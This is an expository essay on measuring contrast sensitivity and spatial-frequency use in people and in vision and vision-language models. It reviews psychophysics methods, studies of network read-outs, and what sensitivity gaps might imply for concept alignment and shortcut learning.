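# Measuring Differences in Perceptual Sensitivity Between People and Vision Models, and What They Reveal About Concepts

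## What perceptual sensitivity is and how it could bear on concepts

Perceptual sensitivity is how readily an observer detects a given kind of visual detail, such as fine stripes or faint shading. Vision scientists have measured it in people since the 1950s. Machine-learning researchers now run versions of the same tests on neural networks, programs that learn to recognize images from labelled examples. The tests are useful because a person and a network can agree on what an image shows while relying on different parts of it.

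A person and a network may both label a photograph of a tabby cat "cat" while relying on different details. The person may rely on the outline (pointed ears, curved back, tail), in which case blurring the picture until the fur became a smooth brown would not change the answer. The network may instead rely on the fur, and would then give the same answer if someone cut the picture into small tiles and shuffled them. The shared label doesn't reveal this difference, and neither does accuracy over a million such photographs, as long as cat outlines and cat fur keep appearing together. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) argues more generally that human-level accuracy does not entail alignment with people, since two systems with equal scores may process images in completely different ways. To find out which detail an observer relies on, an experimenter has to alter the image in a controlled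 way, which requires units for detail.

### Contrast, spatial frequency and threshold

The standard test pattern is a grating, a set of parallel stripes whose brightness rises and falls smoothly as a sine wave. Campbell and Robson (1968), in *Application of Fourier Analysis to the Visibility of Gratings*, define its contrast as the difference between the highest and lowest luminance (the light coming off the brightest and darkest points), divided by twice the mean luminance:

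$$C = \frac{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}{2\,L_{\text{mean}}}$$

If the mean is 100 units and the stripes run from 90 to 110, the contrast is 20/200, or 0.1. A uniform grey field has contrast 0, and stripes whose dark parts give off no light have contrast 1. Photographs have no regular peaks and troughs, so experimenters often measure their contrast as the standard deviation of the pixel values instead. The two measures give different numbers for the same picture, so anyone comparing contrasts across studies should check which measure each used.

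Spatial frequency is how finely a pattern varies, counted in light-dark cycles per degree of visual angle or per image. Tardif, Watson and colleagues (2021), in *The Curve Visible on the Campbell-Robson Chart Is Not the Contrast Sensitivity Function*, illustrate it with a beach: low frequencies carry the boundary between sand and water, while high ones can carry the pole of a parasol several metres away. The idea extends from gratings to every image because of Fourier analysis, which shows that any image is a sum of sine-wave gratings of various frequencies, contrasts, orientations and starting positions. Stripes with hard edges, for instance, at a frequency *f*, are the sum

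$$\frac{4}{\pi}\left(\sin 2\pi f x + \tfrac{1}{3}\sin 2\pi (3f) x + \tfrac{1}{5}\sin 2\pi (5f) x + \dots\right)$$

The first term alone gives soft stripes of the right width, and the later terms sharpen the edges. A low-pass filter, such as blurring, removes those later terms and leaves the soft stripes.

Shape corresponds only roughly to low frequencies and texture to high ones. The cat's outline is a sharp edge, so part of it falls at high frequencies along with the fur. A coarse texture, such as a giraffe's patches, falls at fairly low frequencies.

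Researchers usually describe ranges of frequency by ratio. An octave is a doubling, so 4 to 8 cycles is one octave, and so is 16 to 32. The number of octaves between two frequencies is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. A band from 10 to 80 cycles is three octaves wide because 80 is eight times 10, and the base-2 logarithm of eight is three.

Degrees of visual angle measure how much of the view an image takes up at the eye; a thumb held at arm's length is about two degrees wide. Cycles per degree equals cycles per image divided by the number of degrees the image spans, so 30 cycles across an image that spans 3 degrees is 10 cycles per degree. If the viewer moves closer until the same image file spans 6 degrees, the figure falls to 5 cycles per degree. A network receives the file and has no viewing distance, so cycles per image is the natural unit for it, and any figure in cycles per degree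 depends on an assumption about how large the image would look. One cycle needs at least two pixels, one light and one dark, so an image 224 pixels wide can hold at most 112 cycles across its width.

A contrast threshold is the lowest contrast at which an observer detects a pattern at a set rate, such as half the time. The rate depends on the task. Tardif and colleagues asked people whether a grating was horizontal or vertical, a task where guessing scores 50 percent, and set the threshold at 82 percent correct. Contrast sensitivity is the inverse of the threshold, so an observer who needs a contrast of 0.005 has a sensitivity of 200. The contrast sensitivity function, or CSF, plots sensitivity against spatial frequency. An experimenter can also measure a threshold for recognition by adding visual noise to a photograph until the observer names the object correctly only half the time. An observer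 who tolerates little noise at a given spatial frequency is sensitive to noise at that frequency.

### From pixels to an answer

An image classifier is a network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories. A typical one takes 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, about 150,000 numbers in all, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those before it. The network's representation of an image is the set of numbers that stand for the image at any given stage, from which the network computes its output. The last layer turns the representation into a probability for each category, and the network's answer is the category with the highest probability. Training adjusts the network's internal settings until the probabilities fit labels that people have supplied. The labels don't specify which parts of the picture to use.

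A vision-language model starts in much the same way, with an image encoder that turns the pixels into a representation. A language model then takes in this representation along with a written question and answers in words. Some models of this family, such as OpenAI's CLIP, do not generate text and instead match the image's representation against those of candidate captions. When a model that does generate text answers wrongly, the error can come from the encoder, the language model or the wording of the question, which complicates any claim about what the model can "see".

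Networks of both kinds are open to adversarial perturbations, small changes to an image that someone has computed to make a model misclassify it. With access to the network's internals, an attacker can work out for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would increase the model's error. The attacker nudges every pixel slightly in the harmful direction and repeats, never letting the total change exceed a fixed limit, ε. A person often sees no difference between the two pictures. Adversarial training turns the attack into a lesson. During training, the developer keeps generating such perturbations against the network in its current state and trains it to give the original label anyway. In symbols, training looks for the settings θ that achieve

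$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \text{loss}\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

where *x* is an image, *y* its label, *δ* the perturbation and *f* the network. The inner maximum is the attacker's best move within the limit, and the outer minimum is the network's reply, averaged over the training images. For comparisons with people the method is interesting because it changes which image details a network responds to, though not necessarily in the direction of human vision.

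### Concepts and intentions

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, use the term "concept alignment" to mean that AI systems understand the world through the same concepts that people use. An experiment can measure this as agreement between a person and a model in how they divide the world into kinds and relate those kinds. For example, it can test whether they agree on what counts as a cat, and on whether a cat is more similar to a lynx than to a cushion with a tabby print. Measuring it this way doesn't require first settling whether a network has concepts in the full human sense.

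Rane and colleagues give the example of a model that attaches the word "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs. It labels snowy wolf pictures correctly, but the concept it has attached to the word is snow. They connect this to a puzzle from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word might mean rabbit, undetached rabbit part, or a brief stage in a rabbit's existence, and everything the linguist can observe fits all three. Rane and colleagues argue that shared use of words is not enough to establish mutual understanding, and that the test should be whether the conceptual structure behind the words is shared. Their larger concern is with values. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) uses a formal model to argue that an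 observer who is wrong about someone's concepts can also be wrong about what that person wants.

A model shows intended generalization when it handles new cases by the rule that the people who trained or instructed it had in mind. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains this with the toy task of telling stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons are also smaller, so a model could sort the pictures by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels. Test pictures made in the same way can't show which rule the model uses. A star at the top left separates the shape rule from the position rule, because the first gives "star" and the second gives "moon". The people who set the task meant shape, but nothing in the training pictures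 marks it as the intended rule. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule that works on familiar data but fails on changed data a shortcut. They add that a network with a shortcut still generalizes, sometimes very widely, but in a direction that nobody intended.

### From a sensitivity gap to a departure from intent

With these terms in place, the argument from perception to intent has four steps:

1. The measured sensitivities of people and a model differ.
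2. So different features of the image drive their recognition.
3. So the concepts they have learned differ.
4. So the model departs from human intent on new cases.

Suppose noise in the finest detail disrupts the network's recognition of the tabby but not people's. We might infer that the network relies on the fur, and that it has learned "cat" as something like "surface with this kind of fur". It would then fail to recognize a hairless sphynx as a cat and would mistake the printed cushion for one. This account is plausible, but each inference in it needs its own evidence.

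To begin with, the gap in sensitivity may belong to the measurement. Campbell and Robson had to keep track of both the size of the striped field and the brightness of the screen, because human sensitivity shifts with each. A network has no screen in front of it, so the experimenter has to decide what its pixel values correspond to in luminance and in degrees. If one researcher assumes that the image spans 3 degrees and another assumes 6, their curves for the same network lie a full octave apart, and either might be the one that happens to match people. (The width of a band in octaves escapes this particular trouble, since changing the assumed size multiplies both ends by the same factor.)

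Even if people and models really differ in sensitivity, they may not differ in the information they use. Adding noise to a frequency band tests whether noise there disrupts an observer, while removing the band tests whether the observer needs it. Noise in a band that a network doesn't need could still disrupt it, merely because its training images never contained such noise. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) point out in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* that the two methods disagree even for human observers. Thresholds for faint gratings are an even less direct measure of everyday recognition, because much of what matters in an ordinary photograph is far above threshold.

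The move from features to concepts seems the weakest of the four. A short-sighted person who takes off their glasses may no longer see a cat's fur, only its outline, but they don't acquire a new concept of a cat. Rane and colleagues describe a similar case, in which one person thinks of a red, sweet apple and another of a green, tart one, and the two talk about apples without difficulty. Different sensory details can lead to the same category, which is a reason to measure the levels separately. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) does so by treating agreement in visual strategy, in fine-grained visual similarity and in broad semantic similarity as distinct forms of alignment with people.

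Finally, a model could have a different concept and still do what people want. In *Alignment Games*, Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2026) aim only for "task-sufficient" alignment, which is enough agreement in meaning for the job at hand. A program that sorts holiday photographs into cats and dogs may draw the line between cats and lynxes in a very odd place, but this does no harm if it never sees a lynx. In other tasks, the human rule is not the goal. Geirhos and colleagues mention medical uses, where people may want a system to improve on human performance, so a feature that doctors overlook could be what the developers hoped for.

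A model's concepts can also differ from people's when its perceptual sensitivity does not. For example, a network with a contrast sensitivity function identical to a human's could still learn to apply the word "wolf" to the snow behind the animal, which is large, bright and easy for anyone to see.

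## Measuring contrast sensitivity in people and in models

In Campbell and Robson's experiment, an observer looked at a sine-wave grating on an oscilloscope screen and adjusted its contrast until the stripes were just visible. Repeating this across spatial frequencies gave the contrast sensitivity function. Campbell and Robson also tested stripes with hard edges. The first sine wave in the Fourier series for such stripes has 4/π, or 1.27, times the contrast of the stripes. If visibility depended only on that wave, hard-edged stripes should become visible at 79 percent of the contrast that sine-wave gratings need, and over a wide range of frequencies they did. Observers couldn't tell the two patterns apart until the next wave in the series, at three times the frequency, reached its own threshold. Thresholds for sine-wave gratings therefore predicted thresholds for other patterns, which is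 a good reason to measure the function.

An observer who adjusts the contrast also decides what counts as "just visible", and a cautious person will set the contrast higher. Many laboratories now use a forced choice instead. The experimenter presents two images, only one of which contains a grating, and the observer has to pick it, guessing if necessary. Measuring five points on the curve takes at least 500 trials with a conventional procedure, or about 200 with QUEST, a method that chooses each contrast based on the observer's previous answers.

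### The human curve and what moves it

The human curve is band-pass, with sensitivity highest at middle frequencies and lower on both sides. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics* (Cai, Yin and colleagues, 2025) puts the peak at 2 to 4 cycles per degree, depending on the pattern's luminance and other properties. Sensitivity falls at high frequencies because the optics of the eye blur fine stripes before they reach the retina. For coloured patterns, the limit is how densely the cones, the retina's colour-sensitive cells, are packed. Sensitivity falls at low frequencies because of lateral inhibition, in which neighbouring nerve cells suppress one another's responses, so a brightness gradient that changes little from one cell to the next mostly cancels out. This helps people recognize objects, since shadows and uneven lighting are largely gradients of that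 kind.

Luminance changes the height of the curve. In dim light, sensitivity grows with the square root of the light reaching the retina, so four times as much light doubles sensitivity. In bright light, it levels off. Larger patches of grating are easier to detect than small ones, up to a certain area. Sensitivity also improves as viewing time increases from a brief flash to a few tenths of a second. It improves more for fine stripes than for coarse ones, so the curve for a flashed grating dips less at low spatial frequencies.

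The curve also changes markedly during infancy. Researchers disagreed about what happens in later childhood, so Dekker, Farahbakhsh and colleagues (2020), in *Development of the spatial contrast sensitivity function (CSF) during childhood*, analysed 1,928 published curves and tested 98 children and 50 young adults. In old age, people lose sensitivity mainly to medium and fine stripes. Even among people with normal sight, sensitivity differs by a factor of at least four, according to Baker (2013) in *What Is the Primary Cause of Individual Differences in Contrast Sensitivity?*

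All this makes "the human curve" a slightly awkward standard. One option is to compute the human value for the exact conditions of the test. *castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024) provides a formula for this that takes in colour, area, luminance, spatial and temporal frequency, and distance from the centre of gaze. The formula still describes an average observer. A model half as sensitive as average may be well within the range of ordinary people, and a comparison with a single human curve can't show this.

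### Working out one threshold

Suppose an observer answers yes or no to the question of whether a pattern is present. At each contrast *c* the experimenter counts the share of yes answers, then fits a smooth S-shaped curve through the points. A common choice is the Weibull function:

$$P(c) = 1 - e^{-(c/\alpha)^{\beta}}$$

Here α sets where along the contrast scale the curve rises and β sets how steeply. With α = 0.02 and β = 3, the observer says yes to 12 percent of patterns at contrast 0.01 and to 97 percent at 0.03. To find the 50 percent threshold, set P to 0.5, which requires

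$$(c/0.02)^3 = \ln 2 \approx 0.693, \qquad c = 0.02 \times 0.693^{1/3} \approx 0.0177$$

The sensitivity is 1/0.0177, or about 56.

A forced choice between two images needs a different criterion, because an observer who only guesses is right 50 percent of the time. If this observer detects the pattern with the same probabilities as before and guesses on the remaining trials, the share correct is 0.5 + 0.5 P(c). At *c* = α this comes to 82 percent, the level that Tardif and colleagues used. The same observer then has a threshold of about 0.02 and a sensitivity of 50. The gap between 56 and 50 is small next to the differences between people, but it comes entirely from the change of criterion, and other measurement choices have larger effects. A sine-wave grating with a contrast of 0.02 by the peak-and-trough definition has a contrast of 0.014 when contrast is defined as the standard deviation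 of luminance divided by the mean, which raises the sensitivity from 50 to 71.

This form of the Weibull function also assumes that a blank image never gets a "yes" response, since P(0) = 0, but both people and models sometimes give one.

### Why a network needs a read-out

A person shown the same faint grating twice may detect it once and miss it once, because the nervous system is noisy. The threshold describes that unreliability. A network usually has no such noise. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) note that a deterministic vision-language model produces identical outputs for identical inputs. They therefore varied irrelevant details of their test images (the exact position, the random noise) to get a spread of responses at each level of difficulty.

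A second difficulty is that any change in the pixels, however faint, will normally change the numbers inside a network a little, so an experimenter needs a rule for deciding when the network has "detected" the grating. This rule, called a read-out or decoder, can affect the result. In *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision*, Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026) point out that a clever enough decoder could extract all the information the brain uses for vision from the retina, yet nobody would call the retina a good model of the rest of the visual brain. When a decoder finds human-like behaviour in a network, that behaviour may therefore come partly from the decoder.

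Researchers have tried three ways of measuring contrast sensitivity in networks: training a small classifier on top of the network to judge contrast, measuring the network's response to a grating, and prompting models that can respond in text.

### Training a classifier to judge contrast

Akbarinia, Morgenstern and Gegenfurtner (2023), in *Contrast sensitivity function in deep networks*, examined 240 networks that others had already trained on various tasks. They froze each network and trained a linear classifier (a weighted sum followed by a decision) on its features to pick which of two natural photographs had the higher contrast. They then gave the classifier pairs in which one image contained a sine-wave grating, and lowered the grating's contrast until the classifier could no longer pick the right image. This task is close to the forced choice that people make.

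As in people, the resulting curves were inverted-U-shaped for patterns of light and dark and low-pass for coloured patterns. Networks trained to clean up noisy images or to reproduce their input (autoencoders) came closest to the human curve, though human-like curves also appeared in networks trained to detect edges or recognize objects. Akbarinia and colleagues found human-like curves in every architecture they tried, but in some networks they came from an early layer and in others from a middle or final one.

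Training the whole network on detection instead measures how well it can learn the task. Reith and Wandell (2020), in *A Convolutional Neural Network Reaches Optimal Sensitivity for Detecting Some, but Not All, Patterns*, compared a network's contrast sensitivity with that of an ideal observer, the best possible detector for a given signal in given noise. The network matched the ideal observer for some patterns but not others, so a network can evidently learn to detect faint stripes extremely well when trained to. This doesn't show whether a network trained to name animals uses faint stripes at all. The classifier method falls between training a network on detection and testing one trained only to name animals, because it adds a small amount of contrast training to a network that had none.

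### Measuring the network's own response

Because an autoencoder outputs an image, researchers can compare a grating they put in with the one that comes out. In *Contrast Sensitivity Functions in Autoencoders*, Li, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022) divided the output grating's amplitude by the input's and used this ratio as the network's sensitivity at each frequency. They were testing an old idea that human frequency sensitivity arises because the visual system has to clean up the blurry and noisy image on the retina. Networks trained to remove blur and noise developed human-like sensitivity curves, and the curves of shallow networks were more human-like than those of deeper ones.

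Li and colleagues measured how strongly the network amplifies or suppresses each frequency, without using a contrast classifier or measuring a threshold. Their gratings had contrasts from 0.07 to 0.6, which are all easy for a person to see at middle frequencies, and they fitted two scale factors to compare the results with human data. The shape of the network's curve may well resemble the human one, but its height carries little information about the faintest pattern the network could register.

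Most networks don't put out images, so Cai and colleagues compared representations instead. They tested the image encoders of 45 models, including DINOv2 (trained by Meta on unlabelled images), OpenCLIP (an open re-creation of CLIP) and the encoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion. A typical trial used two images: a uniform grey field and the same field with a Gabor patch on it, which is a grating that fades out towards its edges. They passed both through the encoder, wrote each representation as one long list of numbers, *F*, and computed the angle between the two lists:

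$$S = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{F_{\text{test}} \cdot F_{\text{grey}}}{\|F_{\text{test}}\|\,\|F_{\text{grey}}\|}\right)$$

An *S* of 0 means that the encoder treats the images as equivalent. Plotting *S* over a grid of frequencies and contrasts gives a contour map, in which each contour joins points with the same *S*. If a model shared human thresholds, one of its contours would follow the human curve, because every grating on that curve is equally hard for a person to detect.

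None of the models had such a contour. DINOv2 and the Stable Diffusion encoder were roughly band-pass, but the Stable Diffusion encoder lost far more sensitivity at low frequencies than people do. OpenCLIP and Meta's segmentation model SAM-2 responded erratically from one frequency to the next. Every model lost sensitivity faster than people as the images got darker. Cai and colleagues suspect that this is because most of the training photographs were presumably well exposed, with little to learn from in their dark regions. Many encoders responded more to larger patches, as people do, and DINOv2 roughly matched the human rate of increase.

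To score each model, they sampled *S* at many frequencies, at contrasts from half to twice the human threshold, and checked whether *S* rose with the multiple of the threshold regardless of frequency. The score was a rank correlation, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Scores varied a lot between versions of the same model and appeared unrelated to the version's size or to how well it did at its ordinary tasks. Anyone who reports that OpenCLIP is or isn't human-like should therefore name the version they tested.

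### Asking a vision-language model

Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast sensitivity in multimodal large language models*, asked the model yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a pattern in the image?" instead of using internal read-outs. Their images were patches of random noise, filtered to a narrow band of spatial frequencies. They used 160 contrasts from 0 to 0.8, ten different noise images for each, and 25 wordings of the question. For every frequency and wording, they fitted the Weibull function and took the 50 percent point as the threshold. They then averaged the sensitivities over wordings.

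The eight open models they report on have 2 to 8 billion parameters. Two measures compare each model's curve with a standard human curve. These are correlation, which depends only on the curves' shapes, and root mean squared error, which also depends on their heights.

| Model | Correlation with human curve | Error in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 0.86 | 131.6 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 0.84 | 131.6 |
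| Magma 8B | 0.76 | 131.2 |
| InternVL2.5 4B | 0.69 | 125.2 |
| InternVL3 2B | 0.59 | 125.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.54 | 109.8 |
| InternVL3 8B | 0.37 | 126.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.31 | 130.6 |

Model size doesn't predict agreement with people. The smaller Qwen model has the most human-like curve shape and the larger one the least, while in the InternVL2.5 pair the larger model does better. The two models with the most human-like shapes also have the largest errors, which are equal to one decimal place. That would happen if both models were so insensitive that the error was close to the height of the human curve. A model can thus have a correlation of 0.86 and still miss nearly everything a person would detect at threshold, as long as it misses slightly less in the middle of the range.

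Small changes in the wording of the question often changed the InternVL2.5 models' answers, while LLaVA-1.5's answers were more stable. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues treat this as a lack of linguistic robustness, and partly it must be, because some of the wordings differ only in word order. But others differ in meaning, such as "Is there a noise on the image?" and "Is there a design on the image?" A person looking at a patch of filtered noise could reasonably answer yes to the first and no to the second, so an average over such questions is hard to interpret.

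A model that tends to answer yes will look sensitive on yes-or-no questions, which is the problem forced choice was meant to solve. Kumaran and colleagues found a similar bias in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model that had to say which of two shapes was larger. When the evidence was evenly balanced, it chose "below" on only about 12.5 percent of trials. When the same model had to pick which of two patches had the higher contrast, its choices followed an orderly S-shaped curve. The difference between the scores it assigned to the two possible answers also rose steadily with the difference in contrast. An experimenter with access to those scores can get a graded measure from each trial instead of only a yes or no.

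Hernández-Cámara and colleagues claim that a model's contrast sensitivity curve predicts how it will fail. They took ordinary photographs from ten easy categories and either removed one band of frequencies or added noise in that band, keeping the total pixel change equal across bands. In InternVL3 2B and InternVL3 8B, accuracy fell most in the bands where the model's sensitivity peaked, and the more sensitive model lost more accuracy. (They call the added noise adversarial, but it is random filtered noise that was not computed to cause errors.) The evidence covers only two models from one family, chosen because both had band-pass curves. If photographs carry much of their useful information about objects at middle frequencies, damage there will reduce any observer's accuracy most, whatever its contrast sensitivity. The claim would have much stronger support if models with clearly different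 peaks were each most vulnerable at their own peak.

### Do human-like curves emerge at all?

Two studies seem to conflict. Akbarinia and colleagues found human-like contrast sensitivity curves in every architecture they tested, while Cai and colleagues found no model that followed the human curve.

Cai and colleagues blame the classifier, arguing that training one to compare contrast introduces a bias because the curve then describes the network and the classifier together. This worry is reasonable. The classifier learned from natural photographs, in which coarse variation is much stronger than fine variation, and for that reason alone it could have learned weights that favour some frequencies over others. One control would be to train the same classifier on raw pixels, or on the features of a network with random weights. If the inverted U still appeared, it would not be evidence about what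 the network had learned.

But the angle between representations is also a choice. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues object that it assumes a notion of distance that may be irrelevant to the network. A large change in angle may affect a later layer less than a small one does. Cai and colleagues tried several measures and kept the angle because it agreed best with the human data. Their negative result on detection therefore looks stronger, since no model followed the human curve even with a measure picked to favour agreement. For the same reason, any positive result from this measure is slightly weaker evidence that models resemble people.

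Akbarinia and colleagues also searched at different depths in each network and found the human-like curve at a different level in different architectures, whereas Cai and colleagues used the encoder's output features. A network could easily carry enough information at some layer for a simple decoder to behave like a person, even if its output does not treat equally visible gratings as equally different from grey. If so, the remaining dispute is about which of these facts to call the "contrast sensitivity of the network". I expect the output to matter more for predicting what a model will do with an image, because the later stages of a system work from it, and a human-like signal that those stages don't use can't affect the answer.

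The training task seems to influence a network's contrast sensitivity curve, since studies that measured the curve in different ways found similar effects. Akbarinia and colleagues and Li and colleagues both found the most human-like curves in networks trained on low-level tasks such as removing noise. Vila-Tomás and colleagues compared two networks with the same encoder design, measuring sensitivity as the distance between a network's response to a pattern and its response to a flat image. The network trained to predict how bad people find image distortions had a band-pass curve for light-dark patterns. The one trained to segment scenes such as streets became steadily more responsive as the stripes got finer, unlike the human eye.

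### Units, rounding and the contrast grid

Some choices can shift or cap a model's curve regardless of the read-out. Cai and colleagues assumed 60 pixels per degree, typical of a modern monitor, and acknowledge that the figure is arbitrary. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues assumed 64. Doubling the figure shifts a model's whole curve one octave higher in spatial frequency, so a peak that matched the human peak at 60 would be an octave too high at 120. A fair comparison could slide the model's curve along the frequency axis and report the agreement at each position. Resizing can cause a similar shift, because many vision-language models rescale an image before encoding it, which changes the width of the stripes in pixels.

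Rounding is easier to overlook. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. If a grating centred on level 128 varies by less than half a level either way, every pixel rounds to 128 and the stripes vanish. Given the usual relation between pixel values and light, half a level here is a luminance contrast of about 0.0084, so no model could show a sensitivity above roughly 120 to such a grating, although people can detect fainter ones. If the grating is centred halfway between two levels, rounding instead turns even the faintest sine wave into hard-edged stripes a full level apart. Cai and colleagues avoided both problems by modifying the models to accept fractional pixel values, which is impossible with a commercial model that accepts only standard image files.

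The spacing of the test contrasts also limits what an experiment can measure. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues used 160 evenly spaced contrasts from 0 to 0.8, which are about 0.005 apart. The faintest pattern that isn't blank therefore has a contrast of about 0.005, and any sensitivity above about 200 comes from extending the fitted curve into the gap below that contrast, where there are no data. Meanwhile, more than half the contrasts are above 0.3, where there may be little left to measure. Spacing them by equal ratios solves both problems without adding more contrasts. If the 160 values were spread this way from 0.0005 to 0.8, each would be less than 5 percent higher than the one before.

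### Masking, constancy and clearly visible objects

A faint stain that would show on a white shirt can disappear on a checked one. Vision scientists call this contrast masking, in which a pattern is harder to detect on top of another of similar frequency and orientation. To measure it, an experimenter sets the contrast of a background pattern, called the mask, and finds the threshold for detecting a test pattern laid over it, then repeats this with stronger masks. A mask too faint to see doesn't change the threshold. A barely visible mask lowers it if the mask's stripes line up with the test pattern's. Once the mask is clearly visible, the threshold rises with the mask's contrast.

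Cai and colleagues found much better agreement on this test. The responses of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP roughly followed the slopes of the human data, especially when the mask was random noise, and some versions of each matched or beat ColorVideoVDP, an image-quality measure built to imitate low-level human vision. OpenCLIP's result is odd because its detection results showed no consistent trend. Cai and colleagues suggest that this is due to the training data. Natural photographs are full of patterns on top of other patterns but rarely contain a barely visible grating on a perfectly uniform field, so a network has far more opportunity to adapt to masking than to detection.

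Part of the agreement might come from using angles as the measure. If a strong mask lengthens the representation vector, the same small addition rotates it by a smaller angle, so the added pattern counts as less visible regardless of what the network has learned. This effect alone wouldn't produce the human slope, but repeating the test with distances instead of angles would show how much it contributes.

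Contrast constancy is the tendency of easily visible patterns with the same physical contrast to look nearly equal in contrast, whether they are coarse or fine. In 1975 Georgeson and Sullivan showed observers a reference grating of 5 cycles per degree and asked them to adjust a grating of another frequency until the two appeared equal in contrast. At low contrasts the matches followed the contrast sensitivity function, so a fine grating needed more physical contrast to look as strong. At high contrasts the difference nearly disappeared. For example, if a person's threshold is 0.005 at 5 cycles per degree and 0.05 at 20, they would match a reference contrast of 0.08 by setting the finer grating much nearer to 0.08 than to 0.8, the tenfold increase expected if apparent contrast simply followed sensitivity. Contrast constancy is why a friend's striped scarf doesn't seem to fade as the friend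 walks away and the stripes become finer at the eye.

In the matching test, Cai and colleagues searched for the contrast at which an encoder's response to one grating best matched its response to the other. Only DINOv2 and OpenCLIP came near the human results, and both responded too weakly to very coarse gratings (below 1 cycle per degree). Here too, they tried several ways of encoding contrast and kept the one that gave the best constancy.

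Their second objection, based on constancy, is that earlier work treated the contrast sensitivity function as a description of vision at every contrast. Two observers could have very different thresholds for faint stripes and still give similar weight to a cat's outline and its markings. If so, a gap between a person's curve and a model's is weak evidence that they use different features to recognize ordinary photographs.

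The curve still matters above threshold. Ashraf and colleagues note that masking results become consistent once contrast is expressed as a multiple of the threshold, and that contrast sensitivity also accounts for how constancy breaks down in dim light. The curve also sets a limit on recognition for any observer, since detail below threshold can't contribute to it. In everyday photographs, that limit probably matters most for fine, faint texture, or for objects seen at a distance or in fog.

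### Evidence on the models of 2026

No one seems to have published a contrast sensitivity function for a 2026 frontier model. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues mention including a proprietary model for comparison, but their results cover only small, open models. There are a few related measurements.

The closest test to a contrast sensitivity measurement uses blur. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (Chen, 2026) tested 14 vision-language models on greyscale photographs of objects from 16 categories at eight levels of blur, and compared their accuracy with that of four people who had seen such photographs for a fifth of a second each. Blur reduced accuracy as much in seven of the models, among them Gemini-3.8-Flash, Claude-Opus-5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, as it did in people, meaning that the ratio of the two losses, including its margin of error, lay between 0.80 and 1.25. For Gemini and Opus, the amount of blur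 that brought accuracy halfway down to chance also matched the amount for people. None of the 14 models tolerated more blur than people did.

Chen measured how much recognition worsens when fine detail is removed. A frontier model could match people on this and still be much worse, or much better, at detecting a faint grating. The blur result may be the more useful of the two for the argument about concepts, because the task is to name clearly visible objects.

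*Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (2026) compares how models and people rank a set of processed images by contrast. The rank correlation with people was 0.86 for Qwen, 0.79 for Gemini, and 0.14 for InternVL. It was 0.54 for both Claude and Grok, which was not statistically significant. The reported significance levels correspond to a set of only seven images, so swapping two images in a ranking can change the correlation noticeably. The ranking again involves contrast differences well above the threshold of visibility.

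An experimenter could in principle measure the full curve for a frontier model through its ordinary interface. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues' design would require 40,000 questions for each spatial frequency, because it combines 160 contrasts, 25 wordings and ten images. A forced choice between two images, with the order balanced and each contrast chosen based on earlier answers, might need a few hundred. Standard image files round pixel values, which would still hide the faintest gratings. The experimenter could therefore establish that a model is less sensitive than people, but could not measure a sensitivity as high as the human peak.

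## Finding the frequency band used to recognize objects

A contrast threshold doesn't show whether an observer uses a pattern to recognize anything. A person can see scratches in a bus's paint without using them to recognize the bus. In *The visual filter mediating letter identification*, Solomon and Pelli (1994) distinguish the task of detecting a grating, which only requires telling a pattern from a blank, from that of identifying a letter, which requires sorting it into one of many learned categories.

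Experimenters find which frequencies an observer uses to recognize objects by adding noise to one frequency band at a time and checking where the noise makes recognition fail. They call this method critical band masking, and the band in which noise disrupts recognition is the recognition channel.

### From tones to letters

Harvey Fletcher developed the method to study hearing and published it in 1940. A listener tries to hear a steady tone through a hiss. If the hiss covers only frequencies close to the tone, widening that range makes the tone harder to hear. Past a certain width, called the critical band, the extra noise makes no difference, because the part of the ear that responds to the tone doesn't pick it up.

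Solomon and Pelli applied the idea to letters. They laid noise over a letter and measured the threshold, which is how strong the letter had to be for a person to name it. In one version, the noise contained every spatial frequency up to a cutoff, which they raised in steps. The threshold stays flat while the noise covers only frequencies the person doesn't use, climbs as the cutoff passes through the band the person does use (the channel), and then levels off. The climb was steepest around 3 cycles per letter, and noise containing every frequency above a cutoff gave the same figure. The channel for identifying letters was identical to the one for detecting gratings.

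People use a narrower channel than the letters require. Solomon and Pelli calculated that an ideal observer (the best possible identifier, given the noise) would still use the low frequencies that people ignore. Young and Smithson (2014), in *Critical band masking reveals the effects of optical distortions*, therefore attribute the loss at low frequencies to human vision. They also describe an experiment by Majaj and colleagues (2002) in which people kept using the same channel even when noise covered it and cleaner frequencies were available.

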